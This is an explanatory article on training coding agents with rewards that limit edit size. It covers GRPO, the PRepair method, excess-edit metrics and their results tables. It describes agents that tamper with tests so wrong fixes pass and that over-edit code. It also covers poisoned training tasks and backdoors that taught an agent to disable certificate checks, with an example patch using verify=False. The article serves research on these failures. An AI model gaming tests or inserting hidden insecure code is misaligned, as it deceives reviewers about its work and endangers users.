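# Minimal-change constraints on code edits in the training of coding agents

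## What minimal-change constraints are and what they are meant to prevent

A minimal-change constraint is any rule that requires a coding agent to change as little code as its task needs, or rewards it for doing so. A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to open and edit files, run commands and read the output, often over dozens of steps, before it hands in a result. Developers train such agents largely on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Tests cover only part of what a program does, so an agent can earn full reward even if it also rewrites code that worked, edits the tests themselves or adds something nobody requested. Limiting the size and reach of edits is one response, but a fairly crude one, because such limits measure how much code a change touches, not what the change does.

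### How the training works

Training requires many tasks whose solutions can be checked automatically. These tasks are usually built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project on a site such as GitHub, and the bug reports they address. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) splits each accepted pull request into the part that fixes the program and the part that adds or changes tests. Its pipeline then restores the repository (the project's complete set of files) to its state before the fix and packs it into an isolated container, with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must return fail on the faulty repository and pass once the developer's fix is applied. That fix becomes the reference patch, a known correct solution that others can later compare with an agent's work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks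 drawn from real GitHub issues, is built in much the same way. Its tests include some that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and some that already pass and must keep passing.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in which the agent starts from the faulty repository and works until it submits a patch. If the final patch passes all the tests, the task counts as resolved and the agent receives a reward of 1. If any test fails, the reward is 0. The baseline in *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of 4,518 tasks from ten repositories. Each training step took 16 of these tasks and made eight independent rollouts of each.

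A lone 1 or 0 carries little information, because an easy task yields a 1 for almost any competent attempt. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, deals with this by scoring each rollout against the others on the same task. If the rollouts earn rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Suppose three of eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. The update then makes the text of the passing rollouts more probable and that of the failing ones less. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, set out the quantity that the method maximises. For each piece of text the model wrote, let *r* be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the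 old one. The objective averages

min(*r* · *A*ᵢ, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*ᵢ)

over the whole group and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. The clip holds *r* near 1, which removes the incentive to move far in a single update.

Liufu and colleagues used this method to raise the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, resolved at the first attempt from 27.9% to 38.9%. But the method gives every part of a rollout the same advantage, so if a passing patch contains both the right fix and a stray line, the update makes both more likely. And if all eight rollouts pass, their rewards are equal, none scores above the mean, and the tests provide no signal favoring a three-line fix over a rewrite of the whole file.

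### What a passing test leaves open

Researchers in automated program repair, the older field from which much of this work descends, call a patch plausible if it passes a given test suite and correct if the patched program meets its requirements in general. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, explain that a plausible patch can be incorrect because a finite test suite covers only some of the inputs and situations the program will encounter.

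Benchmark tests leave much of the code's behavior unchecked. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the behavior of SWE-bench Verified's reference patches, for instance by flipping a comparison or skipping the body of a loop, and then reran each task's own tests. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version still passed. When they wrote new tests to catch these versions, the resolved rates of ten leading agents fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%.

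Running more of a project's existing tests does not help much either. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated tests to find passing agent patches that behave differently from the developer's fix. On average per agent, 82.7% of the patches these tests exposed still passed the full set of developer tests. Wu and colleagues stress that a difference is not always an error, since two correct fixes may handle an unspecified input differently. Still, many different programs can earn a training reward of 1, including some the developer would not have wanted.

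### Three things that can slip through

Over-editing means changing more code than a correct fix requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 fixed it by deleting five lines and inserting 60, and both fixes pass the same five tests. Even if the extra code is neither malicious nor wrong, a reviewer has to work out what changed and whether each change is safe. If the rewrite broke something outside the tests, it also affects later users. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) make the same point about a three-line bug that an agent fixes by rewriting fifty lines, but they warn that the length of a patch does not show whether the extra lines were unnecessary.

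Test tampering means changing the tests, or the code that runs them, so that a wrong solution passes. *The Verification Horizon* reports both forms among the shortcuts observed in agents' attempts. The second form is less obvious. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair benchmark in which the faulty program was the interpreter for the programming language PHP. The patched interpreter was also used to help run the tests that checked it. In such a setup, a bad patch can corrupt its own test results without changing a test file.

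A hidden addition is code in a patch that the task did not call for and the tests do not reveal, whether or not it is harmful. Some hidden additions are by-products of over-editing. The more worrying source is a poisoned environment, a training task or test suite that an attacker has altered so that the model learns harmful behaviour. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, built one in which the agent must write a function that downloads a page over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol in which a server proves its identity with a certificate. No recognised authority has signed the test servers' certificates, so a function can pass the tests only by switching off the certificate check. Roesner and Kohno gave these tasks to agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools in response to their scores. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions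 that led it to frequently disable the check on ordinary download tasks afterwards.

That experiment changed only the software around the model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a change to the model itself. A small amount of poisoned data, added to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, implanted a trigger that made the model give harmful answers. These were answers the model should have refused to give, not sabotaged code. It seems reasonable to fear that a coding model could pick up a dangerous line from poisoned tests during GRPO, which would combine the two results, but neither experiment demonstrates this.

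In the poisoned task, the dangerous line is needed code, meaning code whose removal makes a test fail, so pressure towards shorter patches cannot remove it there. That pressure can only affect the habit of writing the line later, on clean tasks, where the line is unnecessary.

### Measuring the size of a change

A rule about the size of an edit needs a way to measure it. A diff is a record of the differences between two versions of files, normally line by line. A patch is a change recorded in that form, which a program can apply. Goel and colleagues define an agent's patch as the diff between the first and final states of the repository, so it excludes anything the agent wrote and later deleted.

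Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It depends on the unit being counted. If a programmer changes a line by renaming the variable `n` to `count`, the distance is 4 in characters, 1 in tokens and 1 in lines. A token here is a unit of the programming language, such as a name, an operator, a number or a bracket, and may differ from the tokens a language model uses. A line-by-line diff usually shows a modified line as one deletion and one insertion, so a raw count of diff lines can be twice the edit distance in lines.

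Zhu, Lim and Kan measure the size of an edit in tokens, because a character count makes an edit look bigger just for involving a long name. Ke and colleagues count lines. They argue that replacing `a = b` with `a = c` alters only one token in three yet changes the meaning of the whole statement, and that developers review changes by the line anyway. Both choices are defensible, but further changes to an already changed line don't increase a line count, whereas every added token increases a token count.

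Both groups strip out comments and formatting before they measure, and both convert the count into a proportion. Ke and colleagues divide by the number of lines in the faulty program. They acknowledge that this treats one changed line in a three-line program the same as ten in a thirty-line program, although the ten lines are more work to review. Zhu, Lim and Kan divide by the token count of the longer version. When a reference patch exists, one can also compute the excess edit distance, which is the edit distance from the faulty code to the agent's version minus the distance from the faulty code to the reference version. A value of zero means that the agent changed as much as the developer did, though not necessarily in the same way.

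### Penalties, limits and scope rules

A size penalty is a deduction from the training reward that grows with the amount of code changed. In its simplest form a failing patch earns 0 and a passing patch of size *s* earns 1 − β*s*, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This breaks the tie among eight passing rollouts: patches shorter than the group's average now get a positive advantage and longer ones a negative advantage. There is a catch in the GRPO formula. When every rollout passes, the mean reward is 1 − β·mean(*s*) and the standard deviation is β·std(*s*), so β cancels and the advantage becomes

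*A*ᵢ = −(*s*ᵢ − mean(*s*)) / std(*s*)

Even a small penalty provides all of the training signal on tasks the model always solves. The choice of β matters only on tasks where some rollouts fail, because there it determines how much more reward a long correct patch gets than a wrong one.

A hard limit rejects any patch that changes more than a set number of lines or files. In training, a rejected patch gets a reward of 0. A limit of 20 lines treats a 2-line patch and a 19-line patch the same, so it excludes large rewrites but does not push the model towards the smallest fix. It also rejects correct solutions that need more than 20 lines.

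A scope rule limits which files an agent may change, not how much it may change. Usually it is a ban on editing tests. Developers already give agents such instructions in their daily work. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) derived a catalogue of engineering requirements from real exchanges between developers and coding agents, then built a benchmark on it. Of the benchmark's 2,836 individual requirements, 518 restrict the scope or amount of change, for example by confining the agent to one directory. Only requirements about testing are more common.

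Scope rules don't prevent unrequested edits inside the files they permit. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine jobs and recorded changes to unrelated files separately from unrequested changes within files. When the agent framework smolagents, running GPT-5, had to complete a missing function, it created, modified or deleted no unrelated file in any sample. But in 50.5% of samples it altered the function's description, which it should have left alone, and a rule about files would have allowed all of those patches.

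### Why a smaller patch leaves less room

The argument for minimal-change constraints is that tests don't check everything a program should do. For untested behaviour, the best available evidence of what the program should do is often the existing code, which people have read and used. An unchanged line still does what it did before, unless something it depends on has changed. When the agent rewrites a line, the tests may be the only evidence that the new behaviour is correct. Rewriting fewer lines leaves fewer places for an unnoticed fault or a hidden addition, and a reviewer is more likely to read all of a short diff.

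That argument is about probabilities, and it can fail in two ways. First, a patch may be too small to be correct. Li and colleagues describe a task from Django, a web framework, in which the developer changed the output format of one function, `escape()`, and also updated a second function, `urlize()`, that reads that output. An agent's patch changed only the first function. It was shorter than the reference patch and passed all the tests, but it was wrong. Wu and colleagues also report that, in experiments on small programs, minimising patches did not by itself stop them from fitting the tests too closely. Second, a very short patch can still do damage, because one argument in one function call may be enough to cause it.

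### Four patches to one function

A small invented case makes these differences concrete. Take a Python function of 12 lines and 100 tokens that downloads the next page of an online catalogue. One token is wrong, the minus sign in this line:

`reply = requests.get(address(page - 1), timeout=10)`

The function fetches the previous page when it should fetch the next. A test that calls it with page 3 and expects page 4 fails.

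Patch A replaces the minus sign with a plus sign and changes nothing else. It is also the reference patch.

Patch B also fixes the bug, but it rewrites 8 of the 12 lines, with 45 token edits. It renames variables, adds input checks and rearranges the error handling. This is clearly over-editing, even though the test passes and the new code may well be sound.

Patch C makes the same correction as patch A and adds an argument to the call on the same line:

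`reply = requests.get(address(page + 1), timeout=10, verify=False)`

The addition is four tokens: a comma, a name, an equals sign and a value. It switches off the certificate check, so anyone able to intercept the connection could read or replace the pages. The test passes because the correct page still arrives. Models learned the same weakness from Roesner and Kohno's poisoned tests.

Patch D changes the expected value in the test file from 4 to 2 and leaves the function unchanged. The test then passes, but the program still fetches the wrong page.

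## PRepair: penalising long edits once the model can fix the bug

A size penalty applied from the first training step pushes a model to write short patches before it can write correct ones. PRepair, which Ke and colleagues released in April 2026 and presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL that July, applies the penalty only once the model fixes a given bug in most of its attempts. The setting is simpler than a coding agent's, because the model receives a problem description and one short faulty program and returns the whole corrected program in a single reply.

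### Edits grow when only correctness counts

Ke and colleagues first trained models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, using plain GRPO that rewarded only correctness. They tracked accuracy and the edit cost *D*(*X*, *Y*), which is the line edit distance from the faulty program *X* to the repaired program *Y* divided by the number of lines in *X*. Both rose during training, and the edit cost eventually passed 0.6, or six line edits for every ten lines of the original.

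A correctness reward does not itself favour long edits, but Ke and colleagues conclude that the model never learned to find the error and instead made large changes until one worked. This may have succeeded because the prompt includes the full problem description, so the model can ignore the faulty code and write a fresh solution. For the LeetCode programming exercises in the Python training set, that may well be easier than finding a subtle mistake.

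A fresh solution also discards whatever the old code got right. In one example, a function has to round a number given as text to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version handled trailing zeros and empty text correctly but swapped the two rounding directions for halves. The model trained with plain GRPO replaced the whole function with one that rounds −14.5 to −14 and fails on empty text. The model trained with PRepair changed only the two wrong lines.

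### Breaking programs to get training data

Programs that are correct except for a fault in one place are scarce, so PRepair has the model produce them. It gives the model a correct program and prompts it to add hard-to-spot bugs by altering, replacing or deleting lines, so that the program fails or returns wrong results.

The model writes 32 broken versions of each program, and many could contain nearly the same bug. PRepair therefore keeps the four versions whose closest pair is least similar, with similarity defined as 1 minus the edit cost between two versions. Ke and colleagues then discard any version that still passes all the tests. This left 10,242 faulty programs from 2,869 LeetCode exercises and 11,200 from 3,033 Verilog tasks.

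### The reward

For each faulty program *X* the model generates a group of eight repairs, *o*₁ to *o*₈, and the tests determine which are correct. If the correct share is at least a threshold α, a switch *T* is set to 1 and the penalty applies to that group. Otherwise *T* is 0. Each correct repair then gets a penalty score

*P*ᵢ = σ((*D*(*X*, *o*ᵢ) − mean) / std)

The mean and standard deviation cover the edit costs of the correct repairs only. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so one enormous rewrite cannot produce an enormous penalty. The reward is

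*R*ᵢ = 1 − *T* · β · *P*ᵢ if the repair is correct, and 0 if it is not.

For the 7-billion-parameter model on Python, the threshold α was 0.8 and β was 0.05. At least seven of the eight repairs must therefore be correct to meet the threshold. Each correct repair then gets a reward between 0.95 and 1, and even the longest gets far more than a wrong one.

Most of this formula appeared earlier in work on shortening the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) applied the same standardised and squashed penalty to the length of correct answers. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, with similar accuracy. PRepair replaces length with edit cost and adds the threshold.

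The reward compares each repair with the model's other attempts at the same bug, not with a reference patch. If all eight attempts rewrite half the program, the smallest edit still gets the highest reward. If seven correct repairs change one line and the eighth changes two, the eighth gets the same penalty a 60-line rewrite would have received in its place.

### Why the penalty waits

Ke and colleagues delay the penalty because applying it too early could harm correctness. When a model rarely fixes a bug, even a clumsy fix is worth reinforcing. *DRPO* (2025) illustrates the danger with a worked example in which adding a penalty on answer length to GRPO lowers the advantage of one correct answer from 1 to −0.17, so the update makes that answer less likely. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar precaution. It ranks the groups in each training batch by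 their share of correct answers and penalises length only in the top fraction. PRepair instead uses a fixed threshold, so its penalty applies to more bugs as the model improves.

With a coefficient β as small as 0.05, however, GRPO's reward normalisation delays most of the penalty's effect anyway. Suppose all eight repairs of a ten-line program pass, four with an edit cost of 0.1 and four with 0.7. The short edits receive a reward of 0.987 and the long ones 0.963. β cancels out when every rollout passes, so the advantages are still +1 and −1, as strong a signal as correct and incorrect repairs receive when half a group fails.

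If one of the long repairs fails its tests, that failure accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the advantages become +0.41 for the short repairs, +0.34 for the long correct ones and −2.64 for the failure. Training still favours the short repairs, but only slightly, so almost all the incentive for small edits comes from bugs that the model fixes every time.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) treats this amplification as a defect because it diverts training from harder problems to small savings in length. The paper therefore removes the division by the standard deviation, which PRepair keeps.

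A larger penalty coefficient risks discouraging correct repairs. At β = 0.05, a correct repair always earns more than 0.95, while the mean reward of a group with at least one failure stays below 0.875, so a correct repair's advantage in such a group is always positive. At β = 0.25, it can turn negative. In a group with six equally short correct repairs, one correct but long rewrite and one failed repair, the rewrite's advantage drops from +0.38 without a penalty to just below zero, so training no longer reinforces a working fix.

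### Counting correct and small repairs together

Ke and colleagues evaluate the result with a metric they call fix_p@k, which counts a repair if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the reference patch. If the reference patch changes two lines, fix_1 allows two, fix_1.5 allows three and fix_2 allows four. Under fix_1, a correct repair therefore counts only if its excess edit distance, in lines, is zero or less.

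The *k* is the number of attempts. If *c* of *n* sampled repairs meet the condition, the chance that at least one of *k* repairs drawn from the sample does so is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Ke and colleagues sampled 20 repairs per bug and averaged this value over all bugs. The established metric pass@k uses the same formula but requires only that a repair pass the tests.

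The PRepair paper presents fix_p@k as the first metric designed for precise repair. Only the way it combines the two conditions is new, since the editing benchmark CanItEdit already reported superfluous changed lines, as Zhu and colleagues point out in their study of over-editing.

### Results on Python and Verilog

The Python benchmark, HumanEvalFix, has 164 functions with bugs inserted by hand. Ke and colleagues built the Verilog benchmark of 352 programs by prompting models to insert common errors. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, and compared PRepair with plain GRPO on the same data. They also tested the untrained models with one sentence added to the prompt: "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." All figures are percentages.

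| Model and language | Method | pass@1 | pass@10 | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | Untrained | 53.78 | 86.48 | 33.72 |
| | Prompt | 50.91 | – | 32.13 |
| | GRPO | 80.52 | 88.43 | 34.27 |
| | PRepair | 79.05 | 81.09 | 67.96 |
| 7B, Python | Untrained | 86.28 | 93.79 | 60.67 |
| | Prompt | 87.23 | 93.23 | 66.52 |
| | GRPO | 89.82 | 91.93 | 47.44 |
| | PRepair | 91.19 | 93.22 | 81.62 |
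| 3B, Verilog | Untrained | 45.91 | 63.57 | 34.08 |
| | Prompt | 44.53 | 60.52 | 34.20 |
| | GRPO | 47.90 | 65.44 | 18.55 |
| | PRepair | 52.64 | 69.93 | 37.40 |
| 7B, Verilog | Untrained | 57.36 | 72.67 | 36.70 |
| | Prompt | 57.07 | 72.10 | 38.00 |
| | GRPO | 68.37 | 72.89 | 8.49 |
| | PRepair | 68.66 | 72.75 | 68.11 |

The dash replaces a misprint. Ke and colleagues report a pass@10 of 63.18 there but a fix_2@10 of 71.92, which is impossible because every repair that counts under fix_2 also passes.

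The difference in edit size between plain GRPO and PRepair is largest for the 7B model on Verilog. The two methods reach almost the same pass@1, but only about one in eight of the GRPO model's passing repairs is as small as the reference patch, compared with nearly all of PRepair's. The Verilog benchmark may slightly inflate both methods' results, since its programs come from the same collection as the training tasks and its bugs also come from prompted models. The Python test is more independent, and about nine in ten of the 7B model's passing repairs there stay within the reference size with PRepair, compared with roughly half with plain GRPO.

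A penalty that counts lines could teach a model to fit more changes into each line. Ke and colleagues rescored the Verilog repairs in tokens and found that this mostly did not happen. On this token-based measure, the 7B model's fix_1@1 was 67.66 with PRepair and 16.34 with plain GRPO.

The smaller model gained less on Verilog. After PRepair, about 71% of its passing repairs were as small as the reference patch, compared with 74% before training. The penalty therefore prevented the growth that plain GRPO caused but did not make repairs more precise than before training. This fits how the penalty works. A model that fixes only about half of the bugs will seldom produce a group with seven or eight correct repairs, so a threshold near 0.8 would leave the penalty off most of the time.

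PRepair also has a drawback, which is clearest for the 3B model on Python. Pass@1 is 1.47 points lower than with plain GRPO, and pass@10 is 81.09, compared with 88.43 for plain GRPO and 86.48 for the untrained model. The pass@10 gap between PRepair and plain GRPO is equivalent to about 12 of the 164 bugs. After PRepair, nine further attempts add only two points to the model's success rate, so it evidently produces much the same repair each time. A developer who samples several repairs and keeps whichever passes would do better with the GRPO model, though its patches would be longer.

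Asking for small changes did little for the Qwen models. It worked better on the two commercial models tested, but not reliably. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both metrics in both languages. On Verilog, GPT-4's fix_1@1 rose from 2.30 to 22.13, but its pass@1 fell from 69.52 to 55.99. Ke and colleagues conclude that training is necessary. Their conclusion is too strong to base on models this old, because a similar instruction shortened repairs in all 50 newer model configurations that Zhu and colleagues tried.

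Models trained with PRepair also make small edits in a language they did not train on. When Ke and colleagues trained on Python and tested on Verilog, plain GRPO lowered pass@1 from 57.12 to 48.81 and fix_1@1 from 36.38 to 10.88. With PRepair, pass@1 held steady and fix_1@1 rose. They take this as evidence that the penalty teaches the model to locate errors. The model could also have simply learned to copy whatever it has no reason to change, which would transfer between languages just as well.

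Repairs that copy more of the faulty program can also be generated faster. Some systems speed up a model by guessing its next tokens from the faulty program and having the model check several guesses at once, and more guesses are right when the repair changes less. On Verilog, PRepair raised the share of accepted guesses from 50% to 60% and the speed from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second, while plain GRPO cut the speed to 15.9.

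### How much the threshold and the coefficient matter

Ke and colleagues varied both settings for the 7B model on Python. A threshold of 0 applies the penalty to every group with a correct repair. No group can reach a threshold of 1.1, so the penalty never applies and the training is plain GRPO.

| Threshold α | Coefficient β | pass@1 | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73 | 81.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06 | 80.27 |
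| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 81.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 77.93 |
| 1.1 | none | 89.82 | 47.44 |

The penalty has a very large effect, but waiting to apply it makes little difference. With β at 0.05, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0 reduces pass@1 by 0.46 points, or about 15 of the 3,280 sampled repairs, and fix_1@1 rises slightly. Ke and colleagues warn that a threshold set too low makes the model neglect correctness, but this comparison gives that warning little support. The row with a threshold of 0.5 shows a clear loss, but its β is also four times as large, so the threshold may not be the cause.

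The coefficient has a clearer effect. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 at the same threshold lowers pass@1 by 2.41 points. It also lowers fix_1@1 by 3.69 points, because a repair has to be correct to count as precise. Waiting to apply the penalty might still matter if the model were weaker or the penalty stronger. The 7B model fixed 86% of the Python bugs before training, so this was a weak test of the threshold, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary with the difficulty of the data.

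### From single programs to agents

All of these results concern short programs known to contain a bug, and replies during training were limited to 1,024 tokens. The model never had to search a repository, decide which files to change or coordinate edits across them. Ke and colleagues leave file-level and project-level bugs to future work. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) tested PRepair on SWE-bench Verified, where it resolved 49 to 102 fewer of the 500 tasks than the four existing systems it was compared with.

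The model also could not tamper with the tests in these experiments, because it only returned a program and had no access to the tests. An agent with write access to the test files could pass by changing a single expected value, and a reward that favours short edits would increase the incentive to do so.

Ke and colleagues also did not include an adversary. The model inserted the training bugs itself, and no one altered the tests to require harmful code. A dangerous argument added to a line that the fix already changes could still count as a precise repair.

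## Training against a known smallest fix

PRepair compares each repair only with the model's other attempts at the same bug. Zhu and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, instead compare each repair with a very small fix, which they know because they inserted the bugs themselves. They measured how much more code existing models change than that fix does, then trained a small model with a reward that subtracts the excess.

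### Bugs made by a script

The benchmark starts from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script altered each solution in one or two places, using 14 kinds of fault. It might turn `<` into `<=`, start a slice one position late, swap `max` for `min` or delete a call to `.copy()`. Zhu and colleagues kept an altered program only if it failed the tests. The reference patch reverses the alterations. The functions average ten lines and 110 tokens. Half of the reference patches change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

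These patches are not always the smallest possible fixes. A program with two faults enters the benchmark if the tests catch either one, so a repair that reverses only one fault may pass. In a later experiment by the same group, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference patch. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) guard against this more carefully by keeping an inserted fault of two to four lines only if every partial repair still fails the tests.

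### Excess distance and added complexity

Call the faulty function *C*, the reference version *G* and the model's version *M*. With *d* for the edit distance in tokens as a share of the longer version, the excess is

*e*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Suppose a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token. A model that changes 20 tokens, without making the function longer, has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Zhu and colleagues average the excess only over repairs that pass the tests, because otherwise a model could score very well by returning the faulty code unchanged.

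A short patch can still make code harder to follow, so they also measure cognitive complexity. This score, devised by the company SonarSource, increases with every break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code, such as a loop or a condition, and increases more when these structures are nested. A loop that contains an `if` scores 3. Added cognitive complexity is the score of the model's version minus the score of the reference version.

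To check both measures, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, each pair for the same program, without knowing which models wrote them. Excluding ties, the majority found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added cognitive complexity matched their choices in only about 70% of cases.

Another annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear. A reward based on the measure would penalise the valid alternatives in the same way as the unnecessary edits.

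### What frontier models add

The table shows seven of the 50 model configurations, all of them reasoning variants. The left half gives results when the model is asked only to fix the function, and the right half when it is also asked to preserve the code. The models' developers have since released newer ones.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Excess | Pass rate with instruction (%) | Excess with instruction |
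|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2 | 0.060 | 92.0 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 0.075 | 93.0 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 0.145 | 87.7 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3 | 0.265 | 77.0 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3 | 0.299 | 83.3 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 0.395 | 81.0 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 0.438 | 78.5 | 0.228 |

Most of these models repair the large majority of the bugs, but the size of their repairs varies widely. In one extreme case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a one-line bug. Those lines check the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Among models that passed all five attempts at the same bug, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

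Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably helps. Under the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Zhu and colleagues then examined the largest repairs. They had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five frontier models, each with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the existing code. Another concern is that 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects without failing the tests. In one such case, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that logs processor usage as one record per line. Its version wrote all the measurements as a single JSON array instead, which could break any program that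 reads the log line by line.

Among 2,644 passing repairs no larger than the reference patch, GPT-5.5 labelled about 40 (1.6%) as changing outputs or side effects. The figure is rough because other models agreed only moderately on that label, but it suggests that a patch can have zero excess and still alter behaviour that the tests miss.

### Asking the model to keep the code

The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The alternative added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across the 50 configurations, that clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and cut the added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. It also raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 configurations.

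Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a model treat the existing code as evidence to preserve rather than a draft to improve. The higher pass rate may have a simpler explanation. Every function here was correct until a script altered one or two places, so any line the model leaves alone is almost certainly right, and rewriting it risks introducing an error. The plain wording may also have encouraged additions, since the model was asked to "complete" a function that was already complete.

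Stricter instructions shrank repairs further. Zhu and colleagues tried several on Qwen3-14B, an open model whose excess was 0.123 under the plain request and 0.074 with the preservation clause. The excess fell to 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 when they set a limit of three lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81% throughout. A three-line limit is harmless on this benchmark because no reference patch touches more than two lines, but it would be much riskier for bugs in general.

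Chai and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for minimal edits on short programs, some of them from BigCodeBench, but they measured precision, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. They allowed two extra lines per bug, so the figures are lenient. They call such prompts "necessary but insufficient". Without the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. With it, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs, but its precision was only 39.7%.

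Models that could retry after seeing test results and error messages fixed more programs, but their precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached about 50% precision. This makes sense if a model can learn from a failing test that something is wrong, but not which of its edits were unnecessary.

### A reward with a break-even point

To see whether training could make small edits the default, Zhu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and 4,141 programming exercises from a set named DeepCoder. Their script put between one and ten faults into each program. During reinforcement learning the model wrote 16 repairs of every faulty program. A repair that failed the tests, or that Python could not parse, earned −0.2. A repair that passed earned

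*r*(*M*) = 0.1 − *e*(*M*)

A correct repair exactly as large as the reference patch therefore earns 0.1. To find where a correct repair earns no more than a wrong one, set the two rewards equal:

0.1 − *e* = −0.2, so *e* = 0.3

A working repair scores below a failed one when its excess is above 0.3. In the 100-token function with one wrong token, a repair of unchanged length reaches this threshold at 31 changed tokens. A repair that corrects the wrong token and otherwise only adds code can change more tokens, because additions also lengthen the version that the distance is divided by. It scores below a failure once it adds 44 tokens. At their average excess under the plain request, GPT-5.5's passing repairs would score about the same as failures, and GPT-5.4's would score lower.

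PRepair has no such break-even point. Zhu and colleagues also describe using a group-mean baseline, where the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, and don't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, differences in edit size keep their original scale.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 repairs fail, four pass with no excess and four pass with an excess of 0.4. Their rewards are −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 respectively, and the average over all 16 is −0.15. The short correct repairs therefore get an advantage of +0.25, the failures −0.05 and the bulky correct repairs −0.15. Training discourages the bulky correct repairs three times as strongly as the failures, but it still encourages the short correct ones.

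Now suppose the model hasn't found a short repair, and eight attempts fail while eight pass with an excess of 0.4. The average reward is −0.25, so the failures get +0.05 and the working repairs get −0.05, and the update makes wrong answers more likely. PRepair's threshold is meant to prevent this. Zhu and colleagues have no such safeguard, though they also started from a model that could already fix most bugs of this type.

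When all 16 repairs pass, *d*(*G*, *C*) is the same for each and cancels when the average is subtracted, so the reference patch has no effect and training favours the shortest repair. A repair that passes with fewer edits than the reference earns more than 0.1, which encourages the model to skip any part of a fix that the tests don't check. The shortened Django patch described earlier, which updated one function but not the second, would have benefited from this.

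The reference matters when some attempts fail, because it determines how large a correct repair can be before it scores below a failed attempt. If a bug requires changing 40% of a function, a plain distance penalty with the same constants would give the developer's own fix a score of −0.3. Penalizing only the excess over the reference would give that fix 0.1.

### Four ways to train

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference repairs. In rejection sampling, the model writes eight repairs of each program and trains on the three smallest that pass. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the smallest passing repair with the largest and trains the model to make the smaller one more probable relative to the larger one.

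Each trained model was tested on the 14 kinds of fault used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as `any` in place of `all` or `break` in place of `continue`. Each was also tested on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming on which the model scored 32.6% before training.

| Method | Pass rate, seen faults (%) | Excess, seen faults | Pass rate, unseen faults (%) | Excess, unseen faults | LiveCodeBench (%) |
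|---|---|---|---|---|---|
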